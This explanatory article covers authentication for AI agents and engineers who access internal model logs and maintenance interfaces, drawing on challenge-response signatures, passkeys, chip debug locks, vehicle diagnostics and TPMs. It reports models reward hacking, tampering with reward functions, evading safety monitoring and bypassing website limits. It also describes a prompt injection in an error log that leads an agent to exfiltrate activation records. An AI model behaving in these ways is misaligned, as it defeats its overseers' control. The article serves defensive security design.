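# Authenticating AI instances and engineers for access to internal logs and maintenance interfaces

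## What is being protected, and from whom?

Companies that develop large AI models keep detailed logs of what their models compute and do. They also run tools that let staff inspect a model while it works, change its settings or replace it with an earlier version. An access system controls who may read the logs and use the tools. As part of that system, authentication checks whether a requester is the engineer, or the running copy of an AI model, named in the request.

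Most of the techniques come from computer security, where companies have long used them for staff and servers. AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and opening files, now need access to many of the same systems. No AI developer appears to have publicly described a system that requires each running copy of a model to sign a fresh challenge before it opens records of a model's internal computation. Combining the techniques for this purpose is still a proposal.

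### Records and interfaces

An internal log is any record a developer keeps of a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning text, tool calls or system events. The most familiar kind is the transcript, which contains the model's input and output text and every tool call (a request for ordinary software to do something, such as run a command or fetch a page). Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it runs automated monitors over transcripts to find models escaping their test environments. It also asks outside testers to monitor a model's thinking.

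Someone who reads transcripts without permission may obtain customers' text, unreleased code and access keys to other systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Back to the Future*, an article on the identity of AI agents, that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Software can also read transcripts it should not have access to. Anthropic found that misconfigured software had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on a model's chain of thought by accident. The company works to prevent this because it is concerned that such training teaches a model to hide its actual reasoning. Someone who can alter transcripts can also erase the traces of an intrusion or plant false ones.

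Activation records store the internal numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. The network works in layers, each of which turns lists of numbers, called activations, into new lists. If a record keeps one list of d numbers for each token (a short piece of text) at each of L layers, it holds T × L × d values for a text of T tokens. For example, 1,000 tokens, 100 layers and lists of 10,000 numbers make a billion values, or two gigabytes at two bytes each.

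Researchers study activations for signs of what a model represents internally but does not write down. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic used such methods, among others, to investigate whether the models had known that the systems were real. Activations derive from the input, so a stolen record of them can reveal confidential text even if the thief never sees the transcript. It may also help a competitor imitate the model. If activations are falsified, an engineer who relies on them will look for a fault in the wrong place, and a detector built from them may miss the behaviour it was meant to catch.

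A maintenance interface is a tool or port through which someone can inspect, debug, reconfigure or alter a running system. Some of these tools only show activations or memory as the model runs, but even these may expose other users' work or secret keys held in memory. Many debugging tools can write as well as read. In a technique called steering, for example, a researcher can replace h, the list of activations at some layer, with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with some trait and α sets the strength. This changes what the model does next without changing the stored model, so a later inspection of the model file would not reveal it.

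Other interfaces control the stored model, its training or the logging itself. In February 2026, Anthropic used such a control to discard three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun to exploit flaws in its training tasks. Engineers resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour began. An intruder with the same control could restore a flawed copy or discard a repair. An intruder who can read the logging settings can see which actions aren't recorded, and one who can change them can turn logging off. Permission to change these settings probably needs the strictest protection of all those described here, because turning logging off would hide every other misuse.

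Some experimental evidence suggests that AI models themselves might misuse these controls. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating, then tested it in scenarios where a second language model simulated the results of every tool call. The trained model was willing to tamper with its own reward function (the program that scores its work) and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Several publicly available Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity scenarios from the same set of tests. The result therefore shows what bad training can produce, and it comes from simulation.

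### Who asks for access

Staff engineers, the traditional users, open logs to repair training runs, investigate incidents and answer customers' complaints. Few of them need access to everything all the time. Anthropic says it has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Standing access is permission that stays in force whether or not anyone needs it.

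Outside evaluators are a newer group. METR, a non-profit research organization in Berkeley, reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about their use. For a later study of Anthropic, the material included benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, according to a statement by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it also plans to embed evaluators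 from several organizations, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

The third group is AI instances, each a running copy of a model with its own context, tools and task. The model only produces text; an agent runtime, which is ordinary software, launches the instance, passes text to it and carries out its tool calls. Citing the same Anthropic post, the newspaper Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised.

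By the company's own figures, monitoring software checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. Mint also reported the company's figures for a second system, which flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reached a human. People cannot approve each request by hand at this scale, so software will have to make nearly all access decisions, using evidence it can check.

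### A failed training run

One case serves as an example throughout. A training run has failed. The model's error rate fell steadily for days, then rose sharply and did not recover. An engineer asks an AI agent to find out why. The agent reads the ordinary system logs, finds no broken machine, and now needs the activation records from the hours before the failure. Its runtime sends a request to the access gateway, the service that checks each request and grants or denies access to the log or interface.

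Before granting access, the gateway has to identify the requester. The name "Claude" is not enough if thousands of instances run the same model, and neither is the engineer's name if the engineer has five agents working on five tasks. The gateway also has to determine which records the request covers, since the last few hours of one failed run expose much less than every run in the archive. It has to establish whose authority the request relies on, because the engineer may be entitled to read these records but not to let an agent read them, or may have asked for a diagnosis without thinking about activation records at all. Finally, it needs a key to prove the claim, which could belong to the engineer, the runtime or this one instance.

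Security engineers divide the gateway's work into three steps. In identification, the requester claims an identity, such as instance 4,172 working for a certain engineer. In authentication, the gateway tests that claim against evidence, such as a signature that only the holder of that instance's key could have made. In authorization, the gateway decides what the authenticated requester may do. The steps can fail separately. For example, a gateway may correctly authenticate an agent but let it read every training run in the company because someone wrote a careless authorization rule.

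The steps are also easy to conflate in practice. NIST describes a common arrangement in which people run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts. The agent then has all of the user's permissions, and its actions look like the user's in the logs. That undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show who did something so that the person cannot credibly deny it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while another 45.6% run them on shared keys. These figures cover businesses in general and may not hold for AI developers, but an engineer at a company with shared keys could not answer even the first of the gateway's questions.

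### Keys, signatures and bearer credentials

The simplest way to authenticate is with a shared secret, such as an API key. An API key is a long random string that a program sends with each request, and the service accepts any request that carries a valid one. This makes it a bearer credential, and NIST points out that such a key does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it. Because the key is sent with every request, it can also leak from any software it passes through on the way.

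Digital signatures avoid this. The user generates two mathematically related numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The user computes a signature on a message with the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message without the private key, even after seeing many earlier signatures.

A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest such schemes, has the public key (33, 3) and the private key 7. To sign the number 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The checker computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the message. If someone had changed the message to 5 in transit, the check would have failed. The two keys work together because 33 is 3 × 11, and 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3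 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can split 33 into its prime factors can therefore work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers of about 600 digits or more, which no publicly known method can factor in a practical time on today's computers, and real schemes add safeguards omitted here.

Messages are usually much longer than such a number, so the signer first computes a hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single character produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a signature on the hash covers the whole message. Hashes are also useful for logs, because an engineer who has kept the hash of an activation record somewhere safe can later check whether anyone has altered the record.

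The gateway in the example would store only each requester's public key, so a thief who copied the entire list could not use it to impersonate anyone. A valid signature is proof of possession, meaning it shows that the requester holds the matching private key without revealing it. The signature identifies the holder only if someone has already correctly recorded which public key belongs to which engineer or instance. Because an eavesdropper can copy an old signed message and send it again, the gateway asks the requester to sign a challenge, a fresh and unpredictable value.

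### The adversaries

An outside thief wants model weights, customer data or credentials that give access to them. Signatures help most against this adversary, as long as the private key stays secret. Anthropic now lists two dangers besides theft. Its own models might hack their way out of its systems, and someone might use its models, or another company's, to attack those systems from outside.

Authentication will not stop a dishonest insider, who already has a genuine key. Suppose the engineer in the example means to sell the activation records to a competitor. The signature is valid and the task looks routine. Narrow permissions, a second person's approval and a record that the engineer cannot edit can limit the damage or expose it.

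Malicious text can have the same effect even when the engineer and the agent are both honest. Language models read instructions and data in the same stream of text, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a document that an agent is likely to open. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, the failed run's error log might contain an instruction to copy all activation records to an outside address. If the agent complies, the request comes from the right instance with the right key. Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what the agent will do.

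Other code on the same machine is a less visible threat. The runtime, the scripts the agent runs and perhaps other agents may share a computer, and a program with enough privileges can read a key from a file or from memory. If a local service signs whatever it receives, an intruding program can get its own request signed without reading the key. Anthropic advises outside testers to keep API keys outside the environment in which a model works. Attestation, a hardware-backed statement of which software is running, addresses part of the remaining problem.

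Finally, an agent may exceed its task with no attacker involved. NIST warns that even agents with strictly limited permissions can exploit vulnerabilities or pick up forgotten credentials in pursuit of a goal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions in tests and internal use, after which Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. That conclusion is tentative and does not establish that a rogue deployment took place.

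In the example, the agent could go only slightly beyond its task. If the failed run's records do not explain the failure, the agent might use an old API key it finds in a configuration file to open the records of a different run that nobody asked it to examine. A gateway that accepts bearer credentials would check only that the key is valid.

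## How does a signed challenge and response unlock an interface?

A challenge-response exchange checks that a requester holds the right private key at the moment of the request. The gateway sends a fresh random value, the requester signs it together with a description of what it wants, and the gateway checks the signature before it opens the log or interface. Websites, servers, chips and vehicles use versions of this exchange. Letting an AI instance use it to open activation records is still a proposal, so the example below is hypothetical.

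### The exchange, message by message

Instance 4,172 needs the activation records of failed run 311 for the six hours before the error rate rose. Its runtime connects to the gateway and requests read access, giving the instance's name, the run and the hours. Any program could send the same text, so the gateway does not grant access yet.

The gateway generates a challenge of 256 random bits. It stores the challenge beside the request, sets a deadline one minute ahead and sends both values to the runtime. The runtime then puts together the message that the instance's key will sign:

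| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Access request, version 1 |
| Challenge | 256 random bits from the gateway |
| Requester | Instance 4,172, working for engineer 86 |
| Target | Activation gateway A |
| Action | Read |
| Object | Activation records of run 311, 02:00 to 08:00 |
| Expiry | 14:01:00 |

The signature is s = Sign(k, m), where k is the instance's private key and m contains all seven fields in a fixed order. Each field needs its length written in front of it. Otherwise "run 31" followed by "1" would produce the same text as "run 3" followed by "11", and one signature could cover two different requests. The purpose field matters if the key also signs other things, such as log entries, because an attacker might disguise an access request as one of those. The key can be kept in a separate signing service, where the model can't access it.

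The runtime sends s to the gateway, which looks up the challenge in its own list and checks that it is unused and that its deadline has not passed. In the same step, the gateway marks the challenge as used, because otherwise two copies of an answer that arrived together might both succeed. It then rebuilds m from the request it stored at the start, so the requester cannot enlarge the request after receiving the challenge. Finally, it finds the public key registered for instance 4,172 and verifies the signature. A larger system would probably replace the list of keys with certificates, which are statements, signed by an issuer the gateway trusts, that a public key belongs to a particular holder.

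A valid signature completes the authentication. If the gateway's rules also allow this instance to read these records, the gateway opens a session that covers only run 311 and the six hours in the request. The session might last ten minutes, and during that time the runtime doesn't have to answer a new challenge for every block of data, which matters because activation records are large.

### What goes wrong when a field is missing

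Without the challenge, an attacker could record a valid message and send it again to gain access, which is called a replay attack. A timestamp reduces the risk, but a copy sent within the permitted period still works unless the gateway checks it against a record of every message it has accepted.

An attacker can also intercept an answer and deliver it hours later. The gateway has not received this answer before, so its list of used challenges does not block it. The expiry field limits the delay to one minute. The runtime's clock does not have to be right, because the gateway sets and checks the deadline.

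Signing the requester's name matters most when several agents share a key. Suppose one runtime signs for five instances and leaves the name out of the signed message. An attacker who can alter traffic could change the name in the unsigned part of the request from instance 4,172 to instance 4,173. The signature would still be valid, and the log would show the wrong agent.

Names also help against reflection, an attack on protocols in which each side tests the other with the same shared secret. When the gateway challenges an attacker who cannot answer, the attacker opens a second connection, sends the same challenge back to the gateway, and returns the gateway's answer on the first connection. If every answer had to include the name of the side that computed it, the gateway would find its own name and reject the answer. Giving each side its own signing key already stops this basic version,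 because the gateway's signature does not verify under the instance's public key.

If the signed message doesn't name the target service, an attacker can use an answer meant for one service to enter another. Suppose an intruder controls a minor dashboard that agents also open by signing challenges. When instance 4,172 connects to the dashboard, the intruder contacts the activation gateway posing as the instance, receives a challenge and passes it on as the dashboard's own. The instance signs it, and the intruder forwards the answer to the gateway. If the signed message included the target, it would name the dashboard and the gateway would reject it. This check only works if the runtime takes the target's name from its own connection rather than from the incoming message, where the intruder can write any name.

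The signed action and object fields prevent an attacker from substituting a different request. If the instance signed only the challenge, its name and the target, someone able to alter the request in transit could change "read run 311" to "delete run 311", or to an instruction to switch off logging, and the signature would still be valid.

Even with every field present, an attacker can sit between the runtime and the right gateway and relay all the messages unchanged. The signature then correctly verifies. If the gateway replies with a bearer token for the session, the attacker can keep a copy and use it to access the session.

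### How long a challenge has to be

A challenge must not repeat, or an old answer may become valid again. A gateway that picks n-bit challenges at random chooses from 2ⁿ possible values. Any q challenges form about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2ⁿ. The chance of at least one repeat is therefore about q²/2ⁿ⁺¹ when that number is small. For larger values, a better estimate is 1 − e^(−q²/2ⁿ⁺¹).

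| Challenge length | Uses until a repeat has even odds | Chance of a repeat after 10¹² uses |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | About 77,000 | Practically certain |
| 64 bits | About 5 billion | Practically certain |
| 128 bits | About 2 × 10¹⁹ | About 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 256 bits | About 4 × 10³⁸ | About 4 × 10⁻⁵⁴ |

A 32-bit challenge has 4.3 billion possible values. Anthropic's monitors checked about a billion agent decisions in August 2026. If each had needed its own challenge, a gateway using 32 bits would have reached a 50% chance of repeating a challenge in about three and a half minutes. At the same rate, issuing 10¹² challenges would take over 80 years.

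A repeated challenge lets an attacker through the gateway only if the attacker has recorded the answer to it and the other signed fields are still acceptable. Suppose an attacker has 77,000 recorded answers to 32-bit challenges, and the answers have no expiry time. Each new challenge has about a 1 in 56,000 chance of matching one of them, so the attacker would need about 56,000 attempts on average. If the gateway imposed a one-minute pause after every three failures, this would take about 13 days. A signed expiry time would make all the recordings useless long before then, but there is little reason to rely on that, because a 128-bit challenge takes up only 16 bytes.

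A long challenge doesn't help if an attacker can predict it. A faulty generator that always starts from one of 1,000 internal states can produce only 1,000 different first challenges, even if each is 256 bits long. A simple counter never repeats, but an attacker who briefly controlled the signing service could use it to sign next week's challenges in advance.

### Passkeys and the engineer's login

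The engineer who starts the agent also has to log in, and a person is easier than a program to trick into logging in to the wrong site. In phishing, an attacker copies the login page at a similar-looking address. If the engineer types a password and a six-digit code into the copy, the attacker can forward both to the real site within seconds.

Passkeys, already widely used, prevent this by automatically including the target in the signed data. A passkey is a key pair that a phone, computer or small hardware key creates for one website. The site stores the public key. At login the site sends a challenge, and the browser combines it with the site's origin, the address the browser is connected to. The device signs a hash of this data together with a hash of the site's domain name and a flag showing whether the user touched the device. The site checks all of these values. On a fake page, the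 browser will not use a passkey that belongs to the real domain. Even if an attacker obtained a signature there, the signed data would contain the wrong origin and the real site would reject it.

The main advantage over a code is that the engineer does not have to notice the misspelt address. However, malicious software on the engineer's own computer can still connect to the real gateway and request a signature when the engineer expects to touch the key for some other reason. Most hardware keys have no screen, so the engineer cannot see whether the touch will open run 311 or the whole archive. The gateway can at least make the challenge a hash of a fresh random value and the full request. The signature is then evidence of which request the key signed, although the engineer still depends on the browser to display that request accurately.

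Some passkeys sync between a user's devices through an online account, which is convenient but gives an intruder another way to get the key. For maintenance interfaces, a developer would probably want keys that never leave one piece of hardware. Passkeys that require a touch do not suit agents that make requests all night, so an engineer might approve the task with a passkey at the start and have the instance sign its later requests with a different key.

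### Keeping the session tied to the key

After a login, many services issue a bearer token for the session. A thief who copies the token can skip the challenge. Two established methods make the token useless without a private key.

Mutual TLS does this at the connection level. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and signs a hash of the messages exchanged so far, including fresh random values from both sides. Client and server then derive session keys from the same exchange and use them to encrypt and authenticate everything that follows. An attacker in the middle would have to hold two separate connections, and the client's signature for one would fail on the other. The gateway can also write a hash of the client's certificate into the session token and reject the token on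 any connection that uses a different certificate.

Companies often end the TLS connection at a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among many servers. The server behind it doesn't receive the client's signature, so it must rely on the load balancer's report of which certificate the client used. An intruder who can forge that report can impersonate any agent.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) puts the signature into each web request instead. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published it in 2023. The client sends its session token and a small signed proof containing the request's method (such as GET, for reading), the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The token contains a fingerprint of the client's public key. The server checks that the proof's key matches this fingerprint, that the proof is recent and that it fits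 the request. It can also require the proof to include a fresh value from the server, which prevents anyone from preparing proofs in advance.

This works behind a load balancer, but the proof doesn't cover the body of the request or the part of the address after a question mark. If the runtime wrote the run number in the body, an intruder inside the load balancer could change run 311 to run 312 without invalidating the proof. To prevent this, the developer could put the run number in the address before the question mark or add a signature over the whole request. The gateway would also reject the changed request, because its own record limits this session to run 311.

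Neither method protects a key from other software on the same machine that can ask for signatures with it.

### How chips lock their debug ports

Chip makers have dealt with a similar problem for years. A debug port lets an engineer stop a processor, read its memory and load new software. A factory needs these functions, but a customer's device should normally refuse them. An open port can also endanger other systems, because attackers can use a compromised device against systems connected to it, according to Arm, a British processor designer. For a long time manufacturers each devised their own locks, and Arm's *An introduction to PSA Authenticated Debug Access Control* attributes the locks' slow adoption to the lack of a standard.

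Arm's *Authenticated Debug Access Control* (2022) specifies a common protocol for this purpose. Its intended uses include changing device settings, reading memory and extracting logs. Trusted Firmware-M's *ADAC (Authenticated Debug Access Control)* explains the protocol to developers who build it into firmware, a device's basic software.

The engineer's debugging tool asks to begin, and the chip returns a 256-bit challenge. The tool answers with a chain of certificates followed by a signed token, which includes a list of 128 permission bits. Each bit set to 1 requests one kind of access. The signature covers the token's header, a hash of any optional fields and the challenge:

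signature = Sign(k, header ‖ H(optional fields) ‖ challenge)

Here ‖ means that one piece follows the other, and H is a hash function. The chip needs a trusted public key to verify the signature. The manufacturer stores a root key, or its hash, in memory that cannot be rewritten in ordinary use. The root key signs a second certificate, and the key in that certificate signs the token. Arm says chains of two or three certificates are common. A longer chain takes more time to check, but it lets the manufacturer keep the root key offline and rarely use it.

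Each certificate can restrict access to one chip, named by a 128-bit identifier, to a family of chips, or to a stage of the chip's life, such as factory assembly. If two certificates in a chain name different chips, authentication fails. An identifier of all zeros means no restriction, so an issuer who forgets to fill it in may create a certificate that works on every chip that trusts the same root key.

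Certificates also contain a mask, a list of the permissions they allow. The chip combines the lists bit by bit:

P = (R AND C AND S) OR (V AND NOT S)

R is the request, C marks the permissions that every certificate allows, S marks the permissions that the protocol can change on this chip, and V holds the fixed settings for the rest. Suppose a chip has only four permissions: reading logs, reading memory, writing memory and debugging the secure area. A technician requests the first three, so R = 1110. The root certificate allows 1111 and the technician's certificate allows 1100, so C = 1100. The manufacturer has permanently switched off secure-area debugging, so S = 1110 and V = 0000. The resulting permissions are P = 1100, which let the technician read logs and memory but not write memory.

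Arm gives examples of how companies might use these limits. Production-line equipment could hold a certificate for a whole class of devices and keep its key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the key. A software developer could have a certificate for a single device. A technician's equipment could get its token from a cloud service, so the signing key would never be in the workshop.

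The protocol is weaker than the gateway example in some respects. The chip authenticates the debugging tool, but the specification leaves authentication of the chip to others. The chip's identity is also optional in the signed token. An attacker who controls the cable could therefore show the technician one device while passing along a challenge from another. If the technician's certificate covered both devices, the signed response would unlock the wrong one. A certificate limited to a single chip prevents this.

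The standard certificate fields also don't include an expiry date, probably because many chips have no trusted clock. The challenge stops anyone from reusing a token, but whoever holds the key behind an unrestricted certificate can keep making new tokens. Closing access is also less reliable than ending a session on a server. The protocol has a command to lock the port again, but some chips can only do so by restarting, and debug access may remain open after a partial restart.

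### The two vehicle schemes

A modern car or truck contains many small computers called electronic control units. Mechanics connect a tester to read fault codes, change settings or replace a unit's software. Most vehicles use Unified Diagnostic Services (UDS) for this, a protocol defined in the standard ISO 14229. *Beneath the Bonnet*, by Van den Herrewegen and Garcia, describes the diagnostic protocols on these units as often too powerful, so restricting access to them is very important.

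The older method is a service called SecurityAccess, or seed-key exchange. *Unlocking the Potential of Seed-Key Exchange Guide* (Gardiner and Ohr, 2024) reports that it has protected diagnostic and engineering functions in trucks for decades and still does. The tester first leaves the default mode and asks to unlock a numbered security level. The control unit returns a seed, which is usually random. The tester applies a secret function to the seed and sends back the result, called the key. The control unit does the same calculation and unlocks the level if the results match. udsoncan's *Introduction to UDS* explains that the unlocked state usually expires after a short time unless the tester keeps sending a message to show that it is still connected.

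The standard does not define the secret function, and manufacturers have often chosen weak ones. If a function merely adds a secret constant to the seed, anyone who records one seed and its answer can find the constant by subtraction. A stronger function is still vulnerable if the manufacturer uses the same secret across a product line, because every control unit must hold the secret, and so must either every tester or a server that the testers contact. Someone who extracts it from a single device can unlock all the others. The manufacturer may never learn of the theft and cannot cancel the secret without updating the whole fleet.

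*From ECU to VSOC* (Yekta, Loza and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 53 techniques for attacking UDS. Those aimed at SecurityAccess include replaying old answers, guessing, testing whether the seeds are random and reverse-engineering the secret function. Someone who tests the seeds usually requests many of them without answering, and the paper proposes that vehicles record this pattern. It lists no method for detecting someone who only listens, so designers should assume that an attacker has a recording of every past exchange.

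Hochschule Darmstadt's *Paper at ARES conference 2023* reports that a large number of successful attacks on SecurityAccess led to a new Authentication service in the standard's 2020 edition. The service's certificate-based version resembles Arm's protocol. The tester presents a certificate, the control unit sends a challenge and the tester signs it. The control unit needs only public information to check the answer, so reading its memory does not let a thief unlock other vehicles. Geynis (2024) noted in *New UDS Authentication* that production-ready control units with the service were only beginning to appear more than four years after that edition.

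The new service has weaknesses too. Researchers at the Darmstadt university found them by analysing the specification mathematically, and verified fixes by the same means. Lauser, Munoz Molto and Krauß (2024), in *(Un)authenticated Diagnostic Services*, then tested the weaknesses by placing an attacker between a tester and a control unit, both simulated with a standard industry tool. The attacker could manipulate the communication while the tester treated it as authenticated and encrypted, and software that followed the standard could not detect this. The fixes added comparatively little overhead. The simulated attack shows that a signed challenge can succeed without protecting the messages that follow. *Analysis of the DoIP Protocol for Security Vulnerabilities* (2022) points out that UDS itself does not protect the data it carries and depends on the underlying connection to do so.

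Vehicle makers also protect the secrets with hardware. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes security modules that store diagnostic credentials and answer challenges without exposing them to a vehicle's application software. This makes it harder to clone a control unit's identity by copying its firmware or examining its memory. The protection matters even more when the unit holds a shared secret, since one theft could otherwise affect many vehicles.

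### What carries over to AI systems

An activation gateway can use almost the same exchange. It can issue unpredictable challenges, store only public keys and grant only the access that every certificate in the chain allows. It can also watch for requesters that collect challenges without answering them, as the vehicle researchers suggested. In some ways this is easier on a server than on a chip. A server has a reliable clock, so certificates can expire within minutes, and its operators can replace a trusted key without recalling millions of devices.

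The requester is much harder to identify than the chip or activation archive being accessed. The tool can identify a chip by a number that the manufacturer can fix in the hardware, but the requester is an AI instance, which is software. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without binding it to hardware. If an operator duplicates the runtime of instance 4,172 along with its memory and key, both copies will sign every challenge correctly, and the gateway will have no way to distinguish the original.

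Arm's security model also depends on the engineer's computer being trustworthy and on an attacker needing physical access to the chip. Designers of a gateway for AI agents can't rely on either, because requests arrive over a network and a prompt injection in the error log may have manipulated an agent before its request is signed.

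## What can identify one running copy of an AI model?

An operator can copy an AI instance together with its private key, so the key identifies one instance only if the developer defines what counts as an instance and makes the key hard to copy. Security chips help prevent copying and also help verify what software a machine is running, which is called attestation. Companies already use the chips for both purposes on servers, but using them to identify single AI instances is still mostly a proposal.

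### Five answers to the same question

"Which AI is this?" has at least five reasonable answers. For the agent investigating failed run 311, they might look like this:

| Layer | Answer in the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the model's weight files | Which of thousands of instances is asking |
| Configuration | A hash of the system prompt, tool list and settings | Which task the instance is working on |
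| Process | The runtime program that started at 13:40 | Which of its sessions made the request |
| Session | Instance 4,172, diagnosing run 311 for engineer 86 | Whether the software is genuine |
| Machine | The security chip in server 57 | Which program on the server made the request |

A model's name usually refers to its weights. A hash identifies the weight files exactly, and fine-tuning (further training on new data) changes the hash. A processor core that hashes two gigabytes a second needs about 17 minutes for two terabytes of weights, so a developer would split the work among many cores or check the files only when they load.

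An instance's configuration can change its behaviour without changing the model's weights. The configuration includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. If one instance's system prompt includes an instruction to approve every request, that instance will act differently from other copies of the model, and a hash of the prompt would reveal the change. But hundreds of agents may share one configuration, so a matching hash can't identify a single copy.

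The process is harder to identify. An agent runtime often runs on one machine and sends text to a model server on another, which computes answers for many sessions at once. In that case, the server holds the weights but the runtime requests the activation records, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other unless something links them.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that also uses behaviour to identify an AI. It combines a hash of the model with measurements of the model's performance over time, a key, and a signed link to a responsible human. The measurements are meant to expose someone who registers one model and secretly runs another. Because they take time to collect, they would probably work better as a background check than as part of a decision the gateway has to make within a second.

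For run 311, the gateway mostly needs to identify the session. The engineer approved one task, and permission to read these records should not extend to every agent that shares the model, the configuration or the server. The other layers provide supporting evidence, because the gateway can't rely on a session number without verifying that an approved runtime assigned it. The weights matter directly if a rule depends on the model. For example, a developer might bar a model that tampered with monitoring in tests from reading the logging settings.

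### Copies, branches and restarts

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers for individual instances. It defines an instance, roughly one chat session, by its context window (the text the model is working with) and the user who started it. Each identifier has one part shared by all instances of a system and another unique to the instance. It can also link to information such as the system's documentation, past incidents and the instances that created this one.

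The proposal includes tentative rules for copies. If a company saves a session and reloads it later, the session keeps its identifier, because its history still helps explain its behaviour. If a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets its own identifier, linked to the original. An instance assembled from several others also gets a new identifier. Fine-tuning changes the shared part of the identifier, since the result is a different system.

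These rules would help an investigator trace what an instance did, but access control also needs a rule for keys. If instance 4,172 pauses overnight and the runtime reloads it in the morning, it can keep its name, but it should get a new key and a new approval because the engineer may have left the project in the meantime. Each branch also needs its own key so that the gateway's log shows which branch read the records.

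The company also has to detect the copy. Chan and colleagues point out that a user can paste the text of an old session into a new one, which leaves no link between them. If someone copies a whole runtime, the gateway may be able to detect it with a method that web services already use for long-lived login tokens. After each access, the gateway gives the instance a new random value to send with its next request. The original and the copy start with the same value, but the first to make a request receives a new one. When the other later sends the old value, the gateway can detect that two copies exist but cannot determine which is the original, so it should block both. This method would not detect a copy that took over after the original had stopped.

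### Keys and secrets built into a machine

A key that cannot leave its chip is much harder to copy. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or a protected part of the processor, is common in business computers and servers. Its manufacturer typically gives it an endorsement key, a built-in key pair with a certificate for the public key.

The TPM normally signs everyday statements with separate attestation keys that it creates for that purpose, rather than with this key. Before certifying a new attestation key, a certificate issuer has to confirm that both keys are in the same chip. The issuer encrypts a random secret so that the TPM can recover it only if it holds both keys. If the TPM returns the correct secret, the issuer certifies the attestation key.

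A TPM also keeps a record of the software that the machine has started. Programs cannot write a chosen value into the registers that hold this record. They can only extend them:

new value = H(old value ‖ m)

Here m is the hash of the next piece of software and H is a hash function. If the boot process measures malicious software that starts before the operating system, the final value will differ from the expected one, and later programs cannot restore the expected value. When the TPM receives a challenge, it signs the register values together with the challenge.

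DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, works on chips too small for a TPM. In this specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, the chip contains a secret s₀ that only the earliest boot code can read. Each stage then derives a secret for the next:

sᵢ₊₁ = F(sᵢ, H(cᵢ₊₁))

F is a one-way function and cᵢ₊₁ is the code of the next stage. Before a stage hands over control, it erases or locks its own secret. Suppose c₁ is the firmware, c₂ the operating system and c₃ the agent runtime. If an intruder alters the operating system, the altered system receives a different s₂. It can't compute the correct one without s₁, which the firmware has already erased or locked. Changing any of the three stages therefore changes a key pair derived from s₃. An ordinary software update also changes the later keys, so the developer has to certify them again.

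A developer could continue the chain through the system prompt and the weights. Two sessions with identical software on one machine would still derive the same secret, so the last step would need a unique input, such as the session number in F(s₃, 4172). But the runtime that computes the key for session 4,172 can also compute the key for session 4,173. The chain identifies the machine and its software, so the gateway has to trust the runtime to keep its sessions apart.

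*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a global registry that would tie each agent's identity to a physical device. Each device could support at most one identity in a registry, so anyone who wanted a thousand fake agents would have to buy a thousand devices. The proposal ranks physical TPMs highest and ordinary software keys lowest. Virtual TPMs, which cloud software can create in any number, rank in between because whoever runs that software controls them. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, and was due to expire in October 2026. Its limit of one identity per device would suit an AI developer badly, because a company like Anthropic would need about 30,000 chips to give separate hardware-backed identities to the roughly 30,000 agents on its internal platform.

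### One attestation, from challenge to verdict

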